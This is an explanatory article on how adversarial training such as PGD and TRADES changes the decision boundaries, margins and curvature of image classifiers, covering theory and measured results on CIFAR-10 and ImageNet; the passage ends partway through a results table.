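# How adversarial training changes the decision regions of image classifiers

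## Decision regions and adversarial training

An image classifier is a function that takes an image, as a row of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list. In CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. An image from ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, is usually given to the classifier at 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 150,528 dimensions. The classifier gives a label to every point in such a space, including the vast majority that look like television static.

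In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the classifier's error, and the classifier then learns from the changed image. Researchers developed the method to defend against deliberate manipulation, but it also changes which regions of image space the classifier assigns to each label, and how confidently.

### Regions, boundaries and confidence

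A neural network classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_k(x) = exp(z_k(x)) / Σ_c exp(z_c(x))

The classifier predicts the class with the largest p, and that value of p is its confidence. People call these numbers probabilities, but the formula doesn't ensure that predictions made with confidence 0.9 are correct 90% of the time.

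*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas et al., 2020) describes a classifier as a partition of the input space. The decision region of "cat" is the set of inputs that the classifier labels "cat". The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score, so confidence there is at most one half. With ten classes, an input inside a region can have a confidence barely above one tenth.

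Superlevel sets are useful alongside decision regions. A superlevel set contains every input for which the classifier's confidence in a given class reaches a chosen value. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.9 and calls such a set a "perceptual manifold". The paper reports that robust classifiers typically have 60% to 70% confidence on CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly, compared with 95% or more for many normally trained networks. So a typical cat photograph that a robust classifier labels correctly lies inside its decision region for "cat" but outside its 0.9 superlevel set.

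In a two-dimensional drawing of a classifier that separates cats from dogs, every point is an image. Dots on the left are photographs of cats, dots on the right are photographs of dogs, and the decision boundary is a line between them. Everything left of the line is the cat region. A dot's margin is its shortest distance to the line. The line's curvature is zero where it is straight and high where it bends sharply around a group of dots. If height represents the classifier's confidence in "cat", contour lines connect points of equal confidence. The 0.9 contour encloses the superlevel set for "cat", which contains the images the classifier labels "cat" with at least 0.9 confidence. This contour can lie close to the boundary or far inside the cat region without the boundary moving.

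Drawing decision regions on a sheet of paper is misleading because a flat slice shows only two directions in a space of thousands of dimensions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show different slices through the same image, in which the nearby boundary looks strongly curved, looks nearly flat, or doesn't appear at all. A slice along two random directions usually shows no boundary near the image, because most networks tolerate a good deal of random noise. But for virtually any image, the boundary is very close in some direction.

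### Small changes and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an image altered along such a direction, within a fixed limit, so that the classifier's prediction changes although people would still give the image the same label. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), and it depends on a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

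Colour values run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to between 0 and 1. The common l∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about 0.031, so each colour value may change by up to eight of its 255 steps. On ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255. The permitted images form a box around the original. A margin means little unless its norm is stated, because in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a corner of the 8/255 box lies about 1.74 from the centre in l2 distance, while the usual l2 budget is 0.5.

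Neither the l∞ norm nor the l2 norm closely matches how noticeable a change is to people. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes many of its colour values a lot, but the photograph looks the same. Two other measures are designed to match human perception more closely. SSIM (structural similarity index) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images patch by patch, and equals 1 when the images are identical. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) feeds both images through a trained neural network and compares the internal features, using weights that its designers fitted to human judgements. A lower LPIPS means the images are more alike, and zero means those features don't differ. Both measures are useful for judging an image after it has been altered, but most adversarial training still uses l∞ boxes or l2 balls because they are easy to search.

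### The linear case

With a linear classifier the worst change has an exact formula. Take two classes and the score f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per colour value. A positive score means the first class, a negative score the second, and the boundary is the flat set where the score is zero. Suppose x has a positive score and each coordinate may move by at most ε. The most damaging move pushes every coordinate against the sign of its weight:

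δ = −ε · sign(w)

Each coordinate then lowers the score by ε times the absolute value of its weight, so the total drop is ε‖w‖₁, where the l1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of those absolute values.

For example, if w = (2, −1), b = 0 and x = (0.6, 0.2), the score is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. With ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation moves x to (0.5, 0.3) and lowers the score by 0.1 × 3 to 0.7, so the label does not change. The score reaches zero when ε = 1.0/3, so the l∞ margin of this point is 1/3. Its l2 margin is 1/√5, or about 0.45, and the nearest boundary point in that norm is (0.2, 0.4).

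Adversarial perturbations have a small effect on a linear classifier's score in two dimensions, but the effect grows with the number of coordinates because the l1 norm of the weights does. If the classifier has 3,072 weights, each of size 0.01, an adversarial perturbation with a budget of 8/255 can shift the score by about 0.96. Random noise of the same size per coordinate typically shifts it by about 0.017, some 55 times less, because the noise mostly cancels out.

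Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), using a logistic regression classifier (a linear score followed by a two-class softmax) that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits perturbed using the formula above with ε = 0.25.

Adversarial training of such a model needs no search, because the worst case is known in advance. With labels y = +1 or −1, the ordinary loss log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))) becomes

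log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y·f(x)))

For the point above, the loss rises from 0.31 to 0.40. The extra term resembles L1 weight decay, a penalty on large weights. But as the same paper points out, the extra term is inside the loss, so its effect fades for examples that are already classified correctly by a wide margin, while ordinary weight decay still applies however large the margins are.

### The min-max objective

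A deep network has no such formula, so the worst case has to come from a search. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the version of adversarial training that most later work starts from:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L for the loss (normally cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct class) and E for the average over labelled images. The inner maximization finds the image in the box with the highest loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. If the maximum loss is low enough for an image, the network classifies every point in its box correctly, so the decision boundary must lie outside the box.

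The inner search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss here:

1. Start at a random point inside the box around the training image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
3. Move each colour value one fixed step up or down, according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Clip any value that has left the box back to the nearest wall.
5. Repeat the gradient, the step and the clipping a set number of times, then update the weights on the resulting image with its original label.

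For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 in a box of half-width 8, on the 0–255 pixel scale. Seven steps cover up to 14 units, enough to reach any side of the box from the centre and nearly enough to cross it. Training then takes roughly eight times as much computation, because each weight update needs seven gradient computations before its own.

To test whether this search finds anything close to the worst image, the group started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The end points were far apart, in directions almost at right angles to one another, but their losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. The group conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients would do much better, but conceded that an isolated point with a much higher loss could exist somewhere in the box. The weight update also lacks a full theoretical guarantee.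 Danskin's theorem guarantees that the gradient at the worst image also improves the outer problem, but only for smooth functions and exact maxima, and neither condition holds for these networks. Still, the adversarial loss fell steadily during training, which is evidence that the method works anyway.

Robustness depends heavily on the strength of the inner search. Networks trained with a single large gradient step instead of PGD learned to handle that step but had no robustness to PGD. Network size also matters. Small networks trained against PGD had perfectly robust but useless decision regions, because they gave every image the same label.

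Mądry and colleagues used a drawing to illustrate why adversarial training needs larger networks. In it, a straight line separates two groups of dots but cuts through some of the squares drawn around them. A boundary that avoids every square has to curve. Measurements near real test images, however, mostly show a flatter boundary after adversarial training.

Their wide CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 45.8%.

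### TRADES

That loss of clean accuracy is the starting point of the second widely used method. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Robust error is exactly the sum of the two, so robustness depends on where the boundary lies relative to the data.

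Reducing one part can greatly increase the other. Zhang and colleagues divide the interval from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every point lies within ε of a boundary. A classifier that labels every point "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. It therefore has the lower robust error, and its single decision region covers the whole interval. The example is contrived, since its classes are closer together than the perturbation budget, but it shows that the robust objective can favor a constant classifier in that situation.

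Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term. For many classes the loss on one image, in the form that appears in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization* (2021), is

−log p_y(x) + λ · max over x′ in the box of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one list of probabilities departs from another and is zero when they agree. The second term therefore compares the network's output on the perturbed image with its own output on the clean one, and the label y plays no part in it. The weight λ sets the balance, and a larger λ buys more robustness. (In the two-class formula of Zhang and colleagues λ appears as a divisor, so there a *smaller* λ means more robustness, which can confuse anyone who compares papers.)

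Suppose the network gives the correct class a confidence of 0.6 on the clean image and the same probabilities everywhere in the box. The second term of TRADES is then zero, but the loss of Mądry and colleagues still falls if the confidence at the worst point rises. The second term of TRADES penalizes changes in the probabilities around each image, whatever the confidence level, while the clean term raises the confidence in the correct class.

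The inner search hardly changes. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes it as a few projected gradient steps on the KL term. The search has to start slightly away from the clean image, because the KL term is at its minimum at the clean image itself and its gradient there is zero.

### How robust the best classifiers are

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Geometrically, it is the share of images that lie in the correct region and more than ε from its boundary. Salvatore and colleagues note that any measured value is an upper bound, since a stronger attack may always be found.

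Comparing figures from different papers is risky for that reason. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) provides a public leaderboard that tests submitted classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and accepts lower figures from anyone with a better attack. It admits only classifiers with usable gradients, no randomness and no internal optimisation loop, because defences that break these rules often just make the gradient hard to follow.

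| Data and l∞ budget | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Normal training | 76.52% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best entry | 78.62% | 59.68% |

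The CIFAR-10 rows come from the RobustBench table as of 2 April 2026, and the ImageNet rows come from the list that Croce and colleagues publish with their software, as of 22 May 2026. TRADES used a slightly smaller budget, 0.031. The best CIFAR-10 network dates from 2024 and the best ImageNet network from a December 2023 paper, so the top entry in each table had not changed for some time.

The zero for the normally trained CIFAR-10 network means that every test image it classifies correctly lies within 8/255 of a decision boundary. The leading CIFAR-10 network is far larger than the early ones and was also trained on 300 million synthetic images, so its lead over TRADES does not measure an improvement in the training objective. On ImageNet, the best robust network is more accurate on clean images than the normally trained one, but it is a large transformer, while the normally trained network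 is a ResNet-50, a much smaller and older design.

Robust accuracy figures can also change after publication. One CIFAR-10 entry, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have ranked it first, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%.

### Distance, shape and extent

All these scores measure how many test images are further than ε from the decision boundary. "Geometry" also covers two other questions, and knowing that the margin is larger is not enough to answer either of them.

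One is the shape of the boundary, which can differ between regions with the same margin. In the linear example, the point x has an l∞ margin of 1/3 and a straight boundary, and a random direction from x has an even chance of never meeting that boundary. If the boundary were instead a square of half-width 1/3 centered on x, the margin would still be 1/3, but every direction would lead out of the region within a short distance.

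The other is how far each region extends, and with what confidence. The square is small and the half-plane is unbounded, though x has the same margin in both. Confidence can also change while the regions stay the same. In the linear example, multiplying w by ten leaves the boundary and the margin unchanged, but it raises the confidence at x from 0.73 to above 0.9999 and expands the 0.9 superlevel set almost to the boundary. In real networks, these sets extend well beyond photographs. Salvatore and colleagues start from random noise, follow the gradient of a class's confidence, and arrive at images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. Regions can also include images that people would clearly put in another class, and researchers later searched for these blind spots.

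The adversarial training loss has no term for any point outside the boxes around the training images. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the boxes around all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images together fill less than one part in 10³⁶⁰⁰ of the space of possible pictures. Adversarial training affects the decision regions in the rest of that space only indirectly, through how the network generalises from the boxes.

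## What theory predicts for the decision boundary

Mathematicians have analysed adversarial training in an idealised case with two classes, decision regions that can have any shape, and training that finds the best possible solution. In this case, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the length of the decision boundary, or on its surface area in higher dimensions. The penalty applies only to the parts of the boundary near data. It tends to remove thin parts of decision regions and round their corners. Real networks don't meet these conditions, and the theorems closest to real training hold only for far more images than exist or for much simpler networks.

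### The perimeter penalty

With two classes, labelled 0 and 1, a classifier is simply a set A of inputs. Everything in A gets label 1, and everything outside it, written Aᶜ, gets label 0. Let ρ₀(S) be the share of all images that lie in a set S and have true label 0, and let ρ₁(S) be the share that lie in S and have true label 1. Without an attack, the classifier is wrong about label-0 images inside A and label-1 images outside it, so its error rate, or ordinary risk, is

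R(A) = ρ₀(A) + ρ₁(Aᶜ)

The Bayes classifier gives each point the label that is more common there. This minimizes ordinary risk, so its decision boundary is ideal when there is no attack.

An attack with budget ε succeeds against a label-0 image if some point of A is less than ε away. Such images lie in the dilation of A, written A^ε, which is A together with every point closer than ε to it. In the same way, an attack succeeds against a label-1 image that lies in the dilation of Aᶜ. The adversarial risk is therefore

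R_ε(A) = ρ₀(A^ε) + ρ₁((Aᶜ)^ε)

Each dilation consists of the original set and a strip of width ε around it. Separating out the strips gives

R_ε(A) = R(A) + ρ₀(strip just outside A) + ρ₁(strip just inside A)

This is the split into natural error and boundary error that Zhang and colleagues used to design TRADES. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, showed that the two strip terms, divided by ε, behave like a perimeter:

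R_ε(A) = R(A) + ε · Per_ε(A)

In the plane, a strip of width ε along a boundary of length L has an area of about εL. Dividing by ε leaves about L, with each stretch of the boundary weighted by how many images lie near it. The equation is exact for any perturbation budget, any way of measuring distance and any distribution of images, including a finite training set, as long as the loss simply counts errors.

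Because of the weighting, a boundary through an empty part of image space adds nothing to the penalty, however long or jagged it is. A curved boundary can therefore have a lower penalty than a straight one. In the drawing by Mądry and colleagues, the straight line is shorter than the curved one that avoids every square, but Per_ε measures how many dots lie within ε of the line, and the curved line has none. So the claims that adversarial training shortens the boundary and that it needs a more complicated boundary can both be true.

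The penalty often leaves the exact boundary undetermined. Bungert and colleagues give an example of four points at the corners of a square with side 2ε, where opposite corners share a label. The balls of radius ε around the points touch but don't overlap. Any set that contains both class-1 balls and avoids both class-0 balls has zero adversarial risk, and there are infinitely many such sets, some smooth and some jagged. But they prove that, for the l2 norm, at least one optimal classifier has a boundary without corners, even if the Bayes boundary is rough.

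### Why thin regions disappear

Suppose 100 images lie evenly along a line 10 units long. The ten images in the middle unit form an island of class 1, and the other 90, on both sides of the island, belong to class 0. The perturbation budget is ε = 1.

| Region with label 1 | Errors without an attack | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The island exactly (1 unit wide) | 0 | 30 |
| None | 10 | 10 |
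| The island and 1 unit on each side (3 units wide) | 20 | 40 |

If the region matches the island, every point in it is within half a unit of the class-0 region, so an attack succeeds against all ten class-1 images. It also succeeds against the 20 class-0 images within one unit of the island. Deleting the region makes the classifier mislabel the ten class-1 images even without an attack, but it makes the 20 class-0 images safe. The adversarial risk falls from 30% to 10%, while the ordinary risk rises from zero to 10%.

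Widening the region protects the island but causes errors on class 0, so it is better than deleting the region if the island holds enough images. With 50 class-1 images on the island instead of ten, deleting the region would cause 50 errors under attack, while widening it would still cause 40. The best adversarial classifier would then label 20 class-0 images as class 1. A small island therefore either vanishes or expands into the surrounding class, depending on the density of the data.

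Even an island wider than 2ε can disappear. If the class-1 images fill the middle three units at the original density, a classifier that keeps the island still gets the images in the central unit right under attack. But it makes 40 errors in total, compared with 30 if it deletes the island. At this density, an island has to be more than 4ε wide to survive.

The argument for thin regions works in any number of dimensions. An operation called opening removes from A every part too thin to hold a ball of radius ε. Opening doesn't change which label-1 images are safe from attack, because a safe image has a whole ball of label 1 around it. It also can't enlarge the dilation of A, so it can't put more label-0 images at risk. Opening therefore never raises the adversarial risk. Morris, Murray and Stinson note in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (2026)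 that opening a best classifier always produces another best classifier. The same is true of closing, which fills gaps in A too thin to hold a ball.

### From a tiny budget to a larger one

If ε is tiny, the perimeter penalty is too, and it mainly breaks ties between classifiers with the same ordinary risk. Ties occur where both classes are equally common, because the Bayes classifier can use either label there. Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, showed that as ε approaches zero, the strip-based perimeter converges to an ordinary one, weighted at each point of the boundary by the combined density of the two classes (if those densities are continuous). This type of convergence also let them show that, under certain conditions, the best adversarial classifiers approach the Bayes classifier with the smallest weighted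 perimeter.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-dimensional data that leave the Bayes boundary undetermined in the middle of the plane. With normal training, the boundary there oscillated wildly because the network fitted individual training points. Adversarial training made it much shorter, with long stretches parallel to the axes.

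García Trillos and Murray studied what happens as the budget grows, treating ε as if it were time. Their balance condition, which Morris and colleagues use in their own argument, has a simple form in two dimensions:

ρ₁(x − εν) · (1 − κε) = ρ₀(x + εν) · (1 + κε)

Here ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the densities of the two classes at a point, x is a point on the best adversarial boundary, and ν is the direction pointing straight out of A. The curvature κ is positive where A bulges outwards. Pushing a short piece of the boundary outwards by a tiny amount makes class-1 images at a depth of ε inside A safe and class-0 images at a distance of ε outside A vulnerable. The condition holds because this gain and loss are equal at the best boundary.

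On a bulge, the parallel curve inside the boundary is shorter than the boundary, and the one outside is longer. The potential loss therefore gets more weight, and the boundary must move inward to where class 1 has a clearer majority. If A is a disc of radius 10ε, then κε = 0.1, and class 1 just inside the boundary must be 1.1/0.9 ≈ 1.22 times as dense as class 0 just outside.

In d dimensions, the condition has d − 1 such factors on each side, one for each direction in which the surface can curve. For a sphere with the same radius of 10ε in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the required ratio exceeds 10²⁶⁷. The boundary can bulge that much in every direction at once only if practically no class-0 images lie outside it. A real boundary may curve in only a few directions, which would make the effect far smaller.

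As ε increases, bulges in the decision boundary retreat and dents fill in. This movement is called a curvature flow because its speed depends on how sharply the boundary bends. The derivation assumes that the boundary is smooth, which nobody has proved in general for optimal adversarial classifiers. It predicts flatter boundaries near data, which researchers can compare with the curvature measured in trained networks.

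### How far the boundary moves

Morris and colleagues put a limit on how far adversarial training can move the decision boundary from the Bayes boundary. Within a bounded part of the space, they measure the Hausdorff distance between the class-1 regions that the two boundaries define, which is the largest distance from any point in either region to the other region.

Two bounds apply when the gap between the two class densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. If the boundary is Lipschitz, which means that it can have corners but no infinitely sharp spikes, the Hausdorff distance is at most a constant times √ε. If the boundary is smoother, so that its direction changes at a limited rate, the distance is at most a constant times ε. Both bounds hold for any norm, but the meaning of "smooth" depends on the norm. For the l∞ norm, it includes some shapes with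 flat sides and corners, such as a box.

The proof is by contradiction. If the adversarial region stuck out further than the bound allows, it would reach into an area where class 0 is clearly more common. Cutting a ball out of the region there would lower the adversarial risk, which is impossible because the classifier is assumed to have the lowest adversarial risk already.

A right-angled corner shows why the square root appears. Replacing the tip with an arc of radius r shortens the boundary by (2 − π/2)r, or about 0.43r, so the penalty falls by about 0.43εr if the density weight is 1. But the classifier then mislabels the area between the arc and the old tip. That area is proportional to r², and the gap between the class densities there is proportional to r, so the ordinary risk rises in proportion to r³. The sum of the penalty and the ordinary risk is lowest when r is proportional to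 √ε, so quadrupling the budget ε doubles the radius of the rounded corner.

A disc of radius 1 has no corners. If the density gap equals the distance from the boundary, shrinking the disc's radius by r lowers the penalty by about 2πεr and raises the ordinary risk by about πr², so the best r is about ε. These calculations are heuristic, but they suggest that no better rates are possible.

The new bounds are a big improvement on an earlier one by Morris and Murray, which was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)). For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and a budget of ε = 8/255, ε^(1/(d+2)) is 0.999, so the earlier bound hardly depends on the budget. The exponents in the new bounds don't depend on d, but the constants do. In the smooth case, the constant grows in proportion to d when the other properties of the data stay fixed. Here d times ε is about 96, while no two images are more than 1 apart in the l∞ norm,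 so the bound rules nothing out unless the rest of the constant is below about 0.01.

The restriction to two classes is a limitation here too, because with ten classes three regions can meet, and at least one of them usually has a corner there. Morris and colleagues hope the √ε result will help with this case but haven't extended the proof to it.

### Robustness and accuracy

Earlier theorems were more pessimistic about combining robustness with accuracy. As Morris and colleagues summarise them, Tsipras and colleagues constructed a two-class problem in which no linear classifier has both a low ordinary risk and a low adversarial risk. Nakkiran proved a numerical version for linear classifiers on a particular problem:

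(adversarial risk) + (ordinary risk)^γ ≥ 1, for some γ > 0

If γ were 1/2, for example, a linear classifier that misclassified only 1% of clean images would misclassify at least 90% under attack. Nakkiran argued that this happens because linear classifiers are too simple to be both robust and accurate.

The new bounds partly support this explanation, since an unrestricted classifier can stay close to the Bayes boundary if the budget is small. But they limit only the distance between the two boundaries, and even a small shift through a crowded area can cause many errors. Flexibility also doesn't remove the trade-off at a fixed budget. In the island example, the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk mislabelled all ten class-1 images, even though its boundary could take any shape.

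Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network by about eight percentage points. That could be because the network was too limited, because the perturbation budget was too large for thin parts of the classes, or because there were too few training images. The theorems don't show which explanation is right.

### Finite training sets

The bounds above assume that training uses the full distribution of images. Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite samples, but it requires about ε^(−Cd) images, where C is between 3/2 and 3. For CIFAR-10 with a budget of ε = 8/255, even C = 3/2 requires about 10⁶⁹²⁸ images, while the training set has 50,000.

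This version also assumes that both classes occur everywhere in the domain with at least some minimum density, so any image in the domain, even a clear photograph of a cat, would need a real chance of having the label "dog". The classifier in the theorem labels only the sampled images, so the result doesn't describe the boundary in the space between them.

The perimeter equation still holds exactly for small training sets, but it constrains the boundary much less. If no box around a training image overlaps a box around an image from another class, many classifiers have zero adversarial risk on the training set, as in the four-point example, and none of them incurs a penalty. Which of these classifiers training produces depends on the network and the training algorithm, and the theory of unrestricted classifiers covers neither.

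*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) instead assumes that the images of each class lie on a surface whose dimension, k, is much smaller than that of the whole space. A robust classifier has to be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around each surface. In the paper's model, adversarial training guarantees correct labels only inside balls around the training images. The paper compares this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the label of the closest training image.

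The main example has two flat parallel plates, one for each class, 2 units apart. The balls have radius 1, so balls from opposite plates can touch but not overlap. For a point at height ε above the lower plate, h is the sideways distance to the nearest training image on that plate.

- A ball covers the point if h² + ε² ≤ 1, so h can be at most √(1 − ε²).
- The nearest-neighbour classifier is certain to be correct if that training image is closer than the whole upper plate. This requires h² + ε² < (2 − ε)², so h can be almost 2√(1 − ε).

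With ε = 0.5, the limits are 0.87 and 1.41. The nearest-neighbour classifier can therefore use training images 1.63 times as far apart in each of the k directions. If k is 10, training on balls needs roughly 135 times as many images (1.63 to the power of 10). Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the ratio grows at least in proportion to 2^(k/2). They also argue that the balls cover a vanishingly small share of the tube if the space has many more dimensions than the surface.

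This proof concerns what the balls alone can guarantee. Real networks generalise beyond the balls, since they are robust around many test images outside the training set. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell suggested letting the training attack move each image anywhere within its Voronoi cell, the set of points closer to that training image than to any other. In 2019 they reported better robustness than earlier methods on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but only competitive results on CIFAR-10.

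### An extension to simple neural networks

Lunk and colleagues avoid the enormous sample sizes by restricting the classifier. They study two-class networks with one hidden layer and add weight decay. In their theorem, the number of images n and the number of hidden units both grow while ε and the weight decay shrink together. For l∞ attacks, the best networks then approach a Bayes classifier that minimises

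average over images of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α · complexity(f)

Here f is the network's score and ∇f(x) is its gradient, which measures how strongly the score responds to each colour value. The complexity of f is the smallest weight-decay penalty of any such network that can represent it, and α is the ratio of weight decay to ε. The l1 norm appears for the same reason as in the linear case, with the gradient in place of the weights. Penalising this norm favours gradients with many values at or near zero. Near an image with such a gradient, the boundary depends on relatively few colour values and tends to run parallel to the axes of the others.

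The required number of images no longer has the dimension in its exponent. For example, ε can shrink in proportion to n^(−1/3). However, the theorem describes a limit in which (log n)^(3/2) / (ε√n) approaches zero, and for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 this quantity is still about 5. The theorem also guarantees convergence only on average over the space, so it doesn't bound how far off the boundary can be at a particular point. Training can stop short of the exact minimum if the remaining gap shrinks faster than ε. The objective matches that of Mądry and colleagues only when the loss counts errors. With cross-entropy it is a variant of theirs, much as TRADES is.

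Lunk and colleagues also tested deeper networks, which their proof doesn't cover. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different l∞ budgets and examined existing ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet. Adversarial training reduced the average l1 norm of the gradients and increased the share of gradient values below a fixed threshold, even at small budgets that hardly affected clean accuracy.

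A fixed threshold can be misleading because more values fall below it when the whole gradient shrinks. The group therefore also measured Hoyer sparsity, which depends on how unequal the values are and not on their overall size. Hoyer sparsity also increased with the l∞ budget. Neither weight decay nor adversarial training with l2 attacks increased it, which supports the theory's claim that the effect comes from the l∞ norm. But these measurements are of gradients at images, so they don't show how far away the decision boundary is or how much it curves.

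## Measurements of the boundary near test images

Researchers measure a decision boundary by starting at a real image and moving through image space until the classifier's label changes. Near CIFAR-10 test images, adversarial training makes the boundary flatter and moves it several times farther away, but the boundary still bends enough to come close to each image in dozens of directions. These results come from a handful of networks trained with methods from 2020 or earlier. The measured distances, like measured robust accuracy, are upper bounds on the true values.

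### Curvature in thousands of directions

A boundary in 3,072 dimensions can bend by a different amount in every direction. At any point on the boundary, the plane that contains a given direction and the line perpendicular to the boundary cuts the boundary along a curve. The curvature in that direction is 1/r, where r is the radius of the circle that best fits the curve at that point.

The principal curvatures are the curvatures in a special set of perpendicular directions, including those in which the boundary bends most and least. On the side of a tin can with radius 2, they are 1/2 around the can and zero along its length. The boundary of a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point.

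Let F(x) = z_i(x) − z_j(x) be the logit of the image's own class minus that of a neighbouring class, so that F is zero on the boundary between them. For a direction v of length one along the boundary, the curvature is

κ(v) = −vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of F. With this sign convention, the curvature is positive where the boundary wraps around the image and negative where it bulges towards the image. The principal curvatures are the eigenvalues of the shape operator, a matrix that describes how the perpendicular to the boundary tilts as one moves along it.

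*Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018) measured the boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two small, normally trained convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN. It computed the principal curvatures at the closest boundary point found for each image. Most were close to zero, and the boundary bent noticeably in only a few directions, with a bias towards negative curvature.

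Many of these curved directions were shared across images. The group combined the most strongly curved directions near 100 training images and kept a set of 200. The boundary was also unusually curved along many of them near other images. Random noise has about 25% of its length in the subspace these directions span, compared with 60% to 64% for adversarial perturbations and only about 10% for the difference between two photographs. Noise inside the subspace also changed labels more often than noise outside it, so these normally trained networks were most vulnerable along the directions in which their boundaries curved.

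The decision regions were large. Fawzi and colleagues took pairs of inputs to which CaffeNet, a normally trained ImageNet classifier, gave the same label, and looked for a path between them that stayed inside that label's region. They found one for every pair, even when one input was random noise that they had altered to get the same label as the other. The paths were only about 0.01% longer than straight lines. The algorithm checked closely spaced points along each path, so it could have missed a very short stretch outside the region.

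### Fifty directions to a nearby boundary

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) compared one normally trained and one adversarially trained version of each of two architectures, ResNet-50 and the much larger WideResNet-70-16. The adversarially trained networks had an l2 budget of 0.5. They follow recipes from 2020 or slightly earlier and don't include the 2024 network at the top of the RobustBench table.

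The group chose 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that the networks classified correctly. For each image, the procedure was:

1. Find the smallest change that makes the network give a wrong label, while keeping every colour value between 0 and 1.
2. Find the smallest such change at right angles to the first.
3. Repeat, with every new change at right angles to all the earlier ones, until there are 50.
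4. Pick 100 random directions within the subspace that these changes span, and locate the boundary along each by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

In the first three steps, an optimiser minimises

1 / L(x + δ) + c · ‖δ‖₂

where L is the cross-entropy loss for the correct class and δ is the change. The first term falls as the network becomes more wrong, and the second penalises large changes. The algorithm adjusts the weight c as it runs, and any wrong label will do.

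Each CIFAR-10 image has nine other classes it could be mistaken for. If the boundary with each of them were perfectly flat, each boundary would have one perpendicular direction, and moving at right angles to all nine perpendiculars would never reach a boundary. An ideal search would therefore find at most nine directions. The search found 50 for every image in both the normal and the robust network, so both must have boundaries that bend.

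Paiton and colleagues publish their distances as accuracies, scaled to each network's accuracy on clean images. Converted back into numbers of images, the results for the ResNet-50 pair are:

| l2 distance | Normal, 1st direction | Normal, 10th direction | Robust, 1st direction | Robust, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| More than 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
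| More than 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| More than 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| More than 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

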